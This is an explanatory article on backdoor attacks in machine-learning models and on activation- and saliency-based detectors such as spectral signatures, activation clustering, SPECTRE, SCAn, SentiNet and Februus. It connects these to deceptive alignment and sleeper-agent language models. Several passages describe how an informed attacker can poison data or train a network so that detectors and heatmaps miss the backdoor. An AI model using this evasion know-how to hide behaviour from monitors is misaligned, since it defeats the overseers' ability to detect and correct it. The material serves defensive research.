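# Can an adversary who knows the detector evade attribution-based backdoor detection?

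## Backdoors, detectors and an adversary who knows the detector

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Attackers usually plant one by tampering with the model's training data. Testing the model on ordinary inputs does not reveal the backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Since 2018, researchers have therefore tried looking inside the model for traces that the hidden rule leaves in its computation. Whether an attacker who knows the detection method can remove those traces is primarily a security question, but it also bears on the concern that an advanced AI system might deliberately behave well in training so that it can behave differently later. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares backdoors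 with this possibility. ARC adds that its results carry over only as far as the analogy holds.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the attack with a red square. An attacker pastes the square onto a small share of the training images, whatever they show, and changes their labels to "dog". These images are the poisoned examples, and "dog" is the target class. A model trained on this data still classifies a horse as a horse, but classifies it as a dog if the red square is pasted onto the image.

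The effect can be strong and the loss of ordinary accuracy tiny. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the first papers on the subject, trained a traffic-sign detector in which a yellow square turned stop signs into speed-limit signs. The trick worked on 90.3% of stop signs with the square. On clean signs the detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained honestly. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

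Backdoors work the same way in text. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews, labelled them negative and mixed them into a review classifier's training data. The trained classifier then labelled positive reviews as negative whenever they ended with the signature. Large language models can be backdoored with surprisingly little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

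Why does a model learn such a rule at all? Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training problem as one sum with two parts:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \Big( \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}) \Big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The pairs $(x, y)$ are clean inputs with their labels, and $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ are the poisoned ones. Training looks for a single set of weights that minimizes the total loss. Learning that "red square means dog" is an easy way to reduce the loss on the poisoned pairs without affecting the loss on the clean ones.

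### Who attacks, and what the defender inspects

A data-only attacker can alter some of the training examples, but the victim trains the model. The attacker might post poisoned pages where a web crawler will collect them, and may or may not be able to choose the labels. A training-control attacker trains the model or edits its weights, then hands it over. Gu and colleagues warned about this risk in outsourced training, and their attacker can change anything in the training procedure, including setting the weights by hand.

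A data-only attacker chooses what goes into the formula's second sum. A training-control attacker can also add terms to the formula, including a penalty on whatever a detector looks for. A detector that works against poisoned data may therefore still fail against a training-control attacker, and an evasion that needed control of training is little evidence of what poisoned data alone can do.

Defenders can search the training set for poisoned examples, delete them and retrain. They can examine a finished model to decide whether it contains a backdoor. Or they can watch a model in use and try to catch the inputs that carry a trigger. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training set to search, so they can examine only the model and the inputs it receives. Most of the research addresses that situation. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor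 defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences start from an already trained model.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with two results on language models. A Microsoft scanner designed to reconstruct triggers from the model flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones, though it may miss triggers that vary with context. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers, detected when a sleeper agent (a language model trained to behave harmfully only when a trigger appears) was about to do so. Such a probe can work even if nobody has found the trigger.

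Many detectors also need a trusted set, a collection of examples that the defender knows to be clean, as a standard of normal behaviour. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption in the literature, but it is still a real requirement, and Chen and colleagues designed their detector to work without a trusted set.

### Activations and attribution

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function:

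$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The numbers $a_i$ are the activations of layer $i$ for a given input. Together, a layer's activations form a latent representation, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have representations near one another in this space.

Gu and colleagues could see their backdoor in the activations of one of their traffic-sign models. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture, and the trigger didn't affect the other neurons. Chen and colleagues explain why this is to be expected. The poisoned network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label, but "the reason why they receive this classification is different", and that difference shows up in the activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting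 the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, named the general assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in a model's activations "latent separability".

Attribution means assigning a model's output to its sources, and the word covers three quite different exercises. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort them by the kind of source:

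- **Parts of the input.** How much did each pixel or word contribute? The crudest method covers a patch of the image with a grey square and measures how far the prediction moves. Plotted over the image, the scores make a saliency map. With a patch backdoor, one would hope to see the patch light up.
- **Internal components.** How much did a given neuron or layer contribute? The experimenter disturbs it and watches the output.
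- **Training examples.** How would the model have behaved without this example? The honest way to find out is to delete the example and retrain, which nobody can afford to do for every example in a large set. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They measure how the model's behaviour on one example depends on another, through the parameters that the two share.

Two of the best-known backdoor detectors, Chen and colleagues' activation clustering and the method from Tran, Li and Madry's *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), fit none of these descriptions exactly. Both compute statistics on activations and look for a suspicious subgroup, but neither identifies what caused an output. They count as attribution-based only in a broad sense, because they rely on the source of a decision being visible in the activations behind it.

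The looseness matters because part of a model can respond to a trigger without helping to produce the backdoor's behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied language models of one and eight billion parameters in which a fixed trigger made the model continue an English prompt in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Many of these features did not cause the change of language. Switching off features in the attention and MLP layers, the network's two main kinds of processing block, rarely stopped the change, while switching off features in the residual stream, the running total that all the blocks read from and add to, could stop it. Presumably, an attacker could more easily train away a signal that only accompanies the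 backdoor than one that produces its behaviour, so a detector that relies on the first kind would be easier to evade.

### Why the attacker gets to know the defence

Security researchers evaluate a defence by assuming that the attacker knows exactly how it works, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes this rule from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a key secret, provided that it is easy to replace and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, but the same reasoning applies to backdoor detection.

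The assumption that an adversary knows the detector is realistic for published detectors. Chen and colleagues released activation clustering in an open-source IBM toolbox, so an attacker can run it on a poisoned model before the victim does.

A second argument for deliberately searching for failures applies even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, while someone who searches for it deliberately may well find it. If the deliberate search finds no failure, that is strong evidence that the system will not fail by accident either.

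The literature calls an attacker who knows the detector "adaptive"; a plainer term is "informed adversary". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defence, restricted only by the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An informed adversary therefore still has limits. For example, an informed data-only attacker knows every detail of the detector but cannot control the training process.

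Researchers have been slow to follow this principle. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, complained that all earlier backdoor defences rested on the unstated assumption that the attacker was unaware of the detector. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had considered an informed adversary for about 58% of the defences proposed between 2018 and 2025. The share was higher at security conferences (roughly 67%) than at AI conferences (around 55%). They add that considering such an adversary does not show that a defence works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which deals with hostile instructions hidden in the material a language model reads, similarly criticises much academic work for testing defences only with attacks that don't take them into account. Carlini and colleagues call stopping an attacker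 who is unaware of the defence the "absolute bare-minimum".

### What counts as evasion

An attacker has evaded a detector only if, in the same model, the trigger works, accuracy on clean inputs stays high, and the detector misses the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues call the first two conditions effectiveness and imperceptibility. A model without a backdoor passes every sound detector, but it has no working trigger. If the attacker's target label is "dog", a model that labels every input "dog" always gives the attacker the intended output, but it is too inaccurate for anyone to deploy.

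The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model handles as the attacker wants. For image classifiers, Guo and colleagues leave out pictures that already belong to the target class. If that class is "dog", a correctly classified dog with a red square on it would count as a success even if the trigger had no effect. In one of their language-model experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switches the output from English to German, and counted the share of triggered outputs that switched. Their clean accuracy is the share of outputs without the trigger that did not switch. They also tested phrases that resemble the trigger, to check that these did not activate the backdoor.

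For detectors that clean a training set, Qi and colleagues report the share of poisoned examples removed and the share of clean examples lost. Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, show that neither figure is enough without the attack success rate after retraining. Against one older attack, whose trigger varies from image to image, spectral signatures removed 63.5% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell from 95.3% to 1.1% after retraining. Against another, which works only on images from certain classes, the method removed a similar share, 62.9%, but the attack success rate only fell from 96.5% to 96.4%. On a training set with no poisoned examples, spectral signatures still removed 15% of the clean ones, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

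Detectors that give each input or model a suspicion score need a different metric, usually AUROC. This is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input or backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on where the defender sets the alarm threshold, but a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one input in ten thousand carries the trigger, the monitor will raise about a hundred false alarms for every triggered input it catches.

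Evasion can therefore be partial or complete. A detector performs no better than chance if it discards poisoned examples at the same rate as clean ones, or if its AUROC has dropped to 0.5. Many results fall between chance and reliable detection.

There are three main positions on whether an adversary who knows the detector can evade it, and what that would mean. The first, represented by Tan and Shokri's work, is that the trace a backdoor leaves is only a by-product of careless training, so an attacker who knows what the detector measures can remove the trace and keep the backdoor. The second, which Khaddaj and colleagues come closest to, is that a detector can measure something the backdoor needs in order to work, so removing it would also remove the backdoor. The third is that a deceptive model is not this kind of adversary, because nobody has built it to evade a particular detector, so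 the success of human attackers doesn't necessarily carry over to it.

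## How spectral signatures and activation clustering find poisoned examples

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both appeared in November 2018, and both clean a training set that an attacker may have altered. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then searches the network's activations for the examples that planted the backdoor. Both methods use activations because the raw data shows very little about which examples are poisoned. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried to sort poisoned images from clean ones by clustering. They got 58.6% right when they clustered the pixels and 99.97% right when they clustered the activations of a trained network.

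### Spectral signatures

The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* goes through the training set one class at a time:

1. Train a network on all the data, then record the latent representation $R(x_i)$ of every example with a given label, using a layer near the end of the network.
2. Subtract the class average $\bar{R}$ from each representation, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
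3. Find the direction $v$ in which the cloud is most spread out. Mathematically, this is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction: $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Clean examples are the large majority of a class, so the average lies near them, and a distant minority gets high scores. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that limit from every class, poisoned or not. With a limit of 250 and classes of 5,000 images, it removes 375 images from each class.

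Tran, Li and Madry tested this on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Their triggers were a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. In most runs, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after the removal step. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, which was too few to sustain the backdoor. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. Simpler scores, such as the length of the representation or its projection onto a random direction, worked less well because the scores of poisoned and clean images overlapped.

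Their measurements also show how the poison changes a class. For clean bird images, the three largest singular values, which measure the spread in the three most variable directions, were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. Adding poisoned plane images labelled "bird" raised them to 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The old first and second values seem to reappear, slightly larger, in second and third place, because the poison added a new direction of variation that has the largest value.

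When Tran, Li and Madry merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and poisoned it with cars, the spectral signatures method removed every poisoned image. This is reassuring about naturally varied classes with two large subgroups, which might have a strong direction of their own, but it doesn't settle what happens to rare clean examples. After reading the authors' reply, one of the conference reviewers of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* was still concerned that they had not tested whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm.

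### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also work class by class, using the last hidden layer. Distances between points become less informative in thousands of dimensions, so they first compress each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which describes the data as a mixture of statistically independent signals. Then they run 2-means, an algorithm that divides the points into two clusters that keep each point as close as possible to its cluster's centre.

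Clustering with 2-means always returns two clusters, even when the class contains no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The paper offers three tests for this.

The most reliable way to check a suspicious cluster is to retrain the network without it and see how the new network classifies the removed examples. If a stop sign with a sticker was labelled "speed limit", the new network should classify it as a stop sign. Chen and colleagues divide the number of examples that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label, and treat a ratio below one as a sign of poison. In their experiments, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. The drawback is that this method requires training another network.

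A test that requires less computation compares the sizes of the clusters, assuming that a clean class splits roughly in half. Clean classes often do, but two of them split 30/70. A traffic-sign class with 30% poison split 29/71, so size alone could not distinguish it from those two. The remaining test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11. The same traffic-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without its poison.

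Clustering identified the poisoned examples with 100% accuracy in a traffic-sign dataset and in the film reviews with "travelerthehorse" at the end. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s reduced the accuracy only to 99.9%. The defender can also repair the poisoned examples instead of discarding them. Chen and colleagues restored the true labels and continued training, which removed the backdoor in 14 passes over the repaired examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

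These experiments, though, poisoned a large share of a class, from 10% to 33%. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less. Other attacks need far less poison, and the share matters a great deal.

### Why the groups separate

Qi and colleagues describe two explanations, which they regard as complementary. One is that the trigger's signal overwhelms the other features. A horse with a red square on it still looks like a horse, so to classify it as a dog, the network has to give the square more weight than all the horse-like features combined. Only poisoned examples contain this strong signal, which separates them from the real dogs.

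The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule. Recognising dogs and recognising red squares are unrelated tasks, even though both lead to the label "dog". The network can fit the poisoned examples from the trigger alone, so training does not push it to represent them like dogs.

An experiment by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, fits both accounts. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 images, all from one class. The network then misclassified 54.6% of signs with the trigger across all classes, including classes in which it had never seen the trigger. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. It had evidently learned to link the trigger to the target class largely regardless of the rest of the image.

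Chen and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the true class matters. A poisoned 4 still resembles a 4, and the network must keep 4s apart from 7s to classify clean images correctly. In their plot, the poisoned examples lay close to clean examples of their true classes. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found poisoned images from two different classes partly mixed together. In both cases, the poisoned examples lay away from the clean examples of the target class, which is all the detectors need.

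Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence on what causes the separation. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, they trained networks on the same poisoned images in two ways. With ordinary supervised training, which uses the labels, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. With self-supervised training, which uses no labels, they lay among images of their true class. This held for two attacks, including one in which the poisoned images have correct labels. The results suggest that supervised training is the main cause, with the network pulling the poisoned images together because doing so helps it predict their label. The evidence is not conclusive, since it consists of two-dimensional plots of one dataset. Huang and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that first trains the feature-extracting layers without labels, and later discards labels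 that look unreliable and fine-tunes the whole network with the rest.

If that is right, ordinary training tends to produce separation, but a backdoor does not logically require it. Tran, Li and Madry left this possibility open, saying that an undetectable attack would have to prevent the signature from arising. Qi and colleagues later designed poisoned data to prevent it by weakening both the dominant signal and the shortcut.

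### How far apart is far enough?

Suppose that a fraction $e$ of a class is poisoned. Draw a line through the average of the clean examples and the average of the poisoned ones, and suppose that each group has the same variance $s^2$ along this line. If the two averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the variance of the whole class along the line is

$$s^2\big(1 + e(1-e)d^2\big)$$

The 1 is the ordinary variation within each group, and $e(1-e)d^2$ is the extra variation due to the gap between them. The formula is a special case of an identity that Tran, Li and Madry use in their proof. This table shows the variance relative to that of a clean class:

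| Poisoned share | $d = 2$ | $d = 5$ | $d = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.99 |
| 3% | 1.12 | 1.73 | 3.91 |
| 10% | 1.36 | 3.25 | 10.00 |

With 3% poison and a gap of ten standard deviations, the variance nearly quadruples. With a gap of two, it rises by only 12%.

The defender does not know where the line is and looks for it by finding the direction with the most variance. The poison is therefore visible only if its direction, after the increase, has more variance than every natural direction in the class. In the clean bird images, the largest singular value was 23% above the third largest, and most directions vary much less than those three. A 12% increase in a typical direction would not bring it near the top.

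Even if the clean examples varied equally in all directions, the poison could go undetected, because chance makes some directions in a finite sample look more variable than others. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a result from random matrix theory, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, which shows that a signal below a critical strength does not stand out from the directions produced by noise. In the standard case, the extra variance has to exceed the square root of the ratio of dimensions to examples. For representations with 4,096 dimensions and a class of 5,000 images, this threshold is about 0.9. At 3% poison, the gap has to be more than about 5.6 standard deviations to exceed it. A gap of ten standard deviations adds 2.91, while a gap of two adds only 0.12.

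Even if the defender knew the right direction, it would help only partly at $d = 2$, because the two groups overlap so much. If both groups follow a normal distribution, removing the top 4.5% of scores (1.5 times the true poisoning rate of 3%) would catch a little over 40% of the poisoned examples. At $d = 10$, it would catch practically all of them.

Tran, Li and Madry prove a guarantee in the same terms. If $ed^2$ is at least 6, where $e$ is the poisoned fraction and $d$ is the gap in standard deviations of the most variable direction, then some cutoff on the projection separates nearly all the poisoned examples from nearly all the clean ones. At 3% poison, this requires a gap of about 14. They did not try to find the smallest constant that works, so the method can succeed with smaller gaps, but the guarantee shows that the required gap doubles when the attacker plants a quarter as many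 examples.

Activation clustering depends on the same quantity. 2-means chooses the split that puts as much of the variance as possible between the two clusters. Splitting off the poison puts $e(1-e)d^2$ there, in units of $s^2$. Cutting a normally distributed clean class down the middle puts about 0.64 there, if the clean examples vary equally in all directions. At 3% poison, the correct split wins easily at $d = 10$, by 2.91 to 0.64, and loses badly at $d = 2$, by 0.12 to 0.64. In the second case, the algorithm returns two clusters of mostly clean examples with the poison scattered between them. (This ignores the compression to ten numbers, which changes the figures but not the reason.)

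The formula also suggests that these methods are unlikely to clean the training text of a large language model without changes. There are no classes to divide the text by, so $e$ is the poisoned share of the whole training text. That share was 0.00016% for the largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored. The poisoned documents would have to lie about 1,350 standard deviations away from the rest to produce the same 3.91 as before.

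### SPECTRE and SCAn

Whitening the representations can fix part of this problem. If the poison sits far out along a direction in which clean examples hardly vary, $d$ is large, but the variance in that direction may still be smaller than in directions where clean examples vary a lot. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this is common in practice. Whitening rescales the representations so that clean examples have the same variance in every direction. A direction with 3.91 times the normal variance then stands out, however small its variance was originally.

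To whiten the data correctly, the defender needs the covariance of the clean examples, which describes how they vary in each direction, but has only a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The poison inflates the variance in its own direction, so whitening with the mixture's covariance would shrink that direction and partly hide the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which gives nearly the right answer even if some of the data is corrupt. In one experiment with 125 poisoned images, the method removed none of them without whitening, 51 with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust one.

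Robust estimation in 4,096 dimensions needs far more examples than a class of 5,000 can provide, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to at most about a hundred dimensions. Too few dimensions may leave out the poison's direction and too many make the estimate unreliable, so Hayase and colleagues try a range and keep the number that makes the suspicious examples stand out most. Their outlier score is a compromise between the projection onto the top direction, which works when the poison is concentrated in one direction, and the length of the whitened representation, which works when the poison is spread over several. In a test with 250 poisoned images, length alone left 69 of them in the data, the top direction alone left 97, and the combined score left 30.

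When 125 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 62.7% of the time without any defence. Spectral signatures raised the success rate to 83.4%, because the method removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. SPECTRE reduced it to zero. With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures reduced the success rate to 0.4%. But when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, 500 poisoned images escaped detection by spectral signatures, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time.

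Activation clustering also did poorly. With 500 images poisoned by a single pixel, the attack still worked 82.0% of the time after cleaning, even though Hayase and colleagues had specified which cluster to remove images from. The 2018 results were near-perfect, but the dataset, network and trigger were all different, and any of these can change the gap between the groups.

SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues propose in *Demon in the Variant*, gets its standard of ordinary variation from the other classes. It treats a representation as the sum of two parts:

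$$r = \mu_{\text{class}} + \text{variation}$$

The first part is what makes an image a member of its class, such as a person's facial features. The second is variation such as pose and lighting, which SCAn assumes follows the same distribution in every class. For example, smiling changes different faces in much the same way. So a small trusted set is enough to estimate this shared variation.

For each class, SCAn then tests whether one group or two groups with this amount of variation would better explain the representations. It computes a likelihood ratio for the two hypotheses and flags a class if its ratio is far above those of the other classes. The comparison with other classes matters because a clean class of cats and dogs might also look like two groups. To divide a class in two, SCAn multiplies the difference between the group averages by the inverse of the common covariance. Like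 SPECTRE's whitening, this gives less weight to directions in which images normally vary a lot.

SCAn and activation clustering both caught 95% of the classes poisoned with ordinary backdoors on traffic signs, with no false alarms. Tang and colleagues then used a backdoor that works only on images from one class, which makes the poisoned representations depend on more than the trigger. Activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes to catch 95% of the classes poisoned this way, while SCAn had to flag 0.15%. The comparison may somewhat understate how well activation clustering performs, because Tang and colleagues judged its clusters by the silhouette score instead of the retraining test that Chen and colleagues recommend.

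SCAn requires a trusted set, unlike activation clustering and SPECTRE. The set can be small, as 0.3% of the dataset was enough in one experiment, and the method still worked when up to 17% of the trusted images were poisoned. SCAn also assumes that all classes vary alike, which is harder to check. This assumption is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but Tang and colleagues tested SCAn only on images.

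### Tests by other researchers

Neither refinement has been reliable in every test. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested both against a new attack on small synthetic training sets made by compressing larger ones. SCAn could not reliably identify the target class. SPECTRE separated the two groups well on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on the STL10 dataset, even though the researchers had specified which class it should examine.

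The original spectral method can fail more thoroughly. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the defence could select 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones, and for most pairs of classes it found none. Choosing 135 at random would have caught around 15, so the poisoned images must have been nearer the middle of the class, along the direction the method examined, than many of the clean ones. The researchers attribute the failure to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean images.

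The choice of layer matters too. Both 2018 methods read a layer near the end of the network, where high-level features are expected. *FLARE* (2024) compared layers and found none that always showed the separation. In one version of the BadNets attack, the groups were distinct in the shallow and middle layers and less so in the deeper ones. For an attack that slightly warps the whole image, most layers showed no clear separation. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found a similar problem when it applied activation clustering to language models that process speech. In one attack, the poisoned recordings formed no apparent cluster.

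However, some reported failures come from poor settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested spectral signatures on models that work with program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, and found that the usual settings were not the best ones in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack still worked every time after cleaning with the usual settings. With better settings, such as a different number of top directions, it worked 4.29% of the time. But Le and colleagues found the better settings by measuring the attack success rate after retraining, and a defender can't measure that without knowing the trigger. They propose a substitute measure that takes less computation, and they found no combination of settings that was best against every attack.

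The underlying idea is still in use. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a defence that first sets aside a set of suspicious examples, which also contains most of the clean examples from the target class. To recover those clean examples, it uses the latent representations from an early version of a model trained to learn the backdoor, where the poisoned and clean examples form two clusters. It also measures how well the model fits each example before selecting which ones to keep.

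## How saliency maps are used to find triggers, and how they mislead

Spectral signatures and activation clustering need the training set. Someone who has only the finished model can instead use a saliency map to check which parts of an image a prediction depends on. Two well-known defences, SentiNet and Februus, use Grad-CAM saliency maps to deal with triggers while a model is in use.

### Grad-CAM

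*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a way to explain the predictions of convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of activations, with one cell for each part of the image. One feature map might have high values wherever there is fur, and another wherever there is a red square. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight for the class $c$ in question, then adds up the weighted maps:

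$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The derivative measures how much the score would rise if that activation rose slightly, and the weight is the average of this derivative over all cells. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result, $L^c$, is a heatmap with high values where the image contains features that favour class $c$.

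In a network with the red-square backdoor, the feature map for red squares should have a large weight for "dog", so the heatmap should be brightest over the square. *Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in a backdoored classifier of chest X-rays. On a clean X-ray, the heatmap centred on the lungs. Adding a tiny black trigger over the breastbone shifted the heatmap there. A heatmap from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely than one from the last layer. The paper shows this on one example image and does not measure how often heatmaps locate the trigger.

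### SentiNet

A trigger that works on any image should still work after someone cuts it out of one picture and pastes it onto another. A horse's head is much less likely to turn other pictures into horses. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector on this difference:

1. Divide the image into segments, classify each one, and note the two most confident classes other than the model's actual prediction.
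2. Compute the Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and keep every part with at least 15% of the maximum value. Then subtract the parts that also matter for the other two classes. In a face-recognition example, the first heatmap covered both the trigger and the real face, and subtraction is meant to leave only the trigger.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them the model now assigns to the suspect class.
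4. Paste a region of the same shape filled with noise onto the same images, and record the model's average confidence. This is a control, because a large region can change predictions merely by covering up the object.
5. Compare the two numbers with those from clean inputs, and raise an alarm if they fall outside the usual range.

On average, SentiNet caught 96.2% of attacks and correctly passed 95.4% of clean images. These averages include adversarial patches, which are stickers that fool networks that have no backdoor. On a face-recognition network backdoored after training, SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks. It did worse on a road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues had backdoored with poisoned data, where it caught 114 of 134 attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the worse results to that network's coarser heatmap, which included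 unrelated parts of the sign. A false-alarm rate of 13% would be far too high for a monitor that checks mostly clean images.

SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image, and three quarters of that time went to dividing the image into segments. The paper describes this speed as acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for self-driving cars.

They also tested SentiNet against an informed adversary who could change only the patch. When they optimised patches both to fool an ordinary network and to stay out of the heatmap, the two goals conflicted, and at best about 10% of attempts achieved both. Noise confined to one corner could not move the heatmap far from that corner. Noise across the whole image could produce any chosen heatmap, but their threat model excluded it. They concluded that an adversary gains very little by attacking Grad-CAM.

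That conclusion is reasonable when the network hasn't been trained to produce misleading heatmaps. But a training-control attacker can change the network that produces the heatmap. Chou and colleagues considered only one attack of this kind, in which the attacker trains the network to treat the noise from step 4 as part of the target class. The defender can counter it by choosing the noise pattern after training.

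### Februus

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the trigger from an image instead of rejecting the image, because some systems, such as self-driving cars, can't ignore a stop sign that looks suspicious. It computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's prediction, covers the most important region with a grey box, and uses a generative network to repaint the gap. The original model then classifies the repaired image. Repainting is necessary because removal alone can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%.

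Februus does this to every image, without first checking whether a trigger is present. The defender sets the size of the removed region in advance, choosing the largest size that lowers accuracy on clean test images by less than 2%. Training the generative network requires clean images but no labels.

On four datasets of objects, traffic signs and faces, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. The whole process took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image. On the slowest task, face recognition, Doan and colleagues put SentiNet's time at 23.3 seconds, much longer than the SentiNet paper had reported.

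Februus was tested against several harder triggers. A trigger in several pieces succeeded only 0.32% of the time after repainting. One that covered a quarter of the image succeeded 1.93% of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.6% because the generative network had to fill in so much of the image. The most successful trigger, designed to work only on 50 of the 170 people in a face-recognition dataset, succeeded 15.2% of the time, down from 98.0% without Februus.

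Doan and colleagues went further than the SentiNet tests by training a backdoored network to evade Grad-CAM, penalising it for any heatmap on images with the trigger. A weak penalty had little or no effect on trigger removal. A strong one reduced the network's accuracy, the attack success rate and the network's confidence, which fell below 20% on average. They concluded that hiding the trigger from the heatmap conflicts with making it work. Later work found that this conflict is not general, so it does not support the view that some traces are inseparable from the backdoor.

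### Triggers with no location

Both defences assume that the trigger is small and in one place, and that the map highlights what the model uses. The assumption about the map can fail even when those about the trigger hold, and vice versa.

If the trigger is a photo filter applied to the whole picture, it has no single location for a saliency map to show. Even an accurate map would highlight much of the image, or the areas where the filter had the most effect. Neither result helps the defender much, because cutting out one region and pasting it elsewhere transfers only part of the trigger, and removing the entire trigger means removing the picture.

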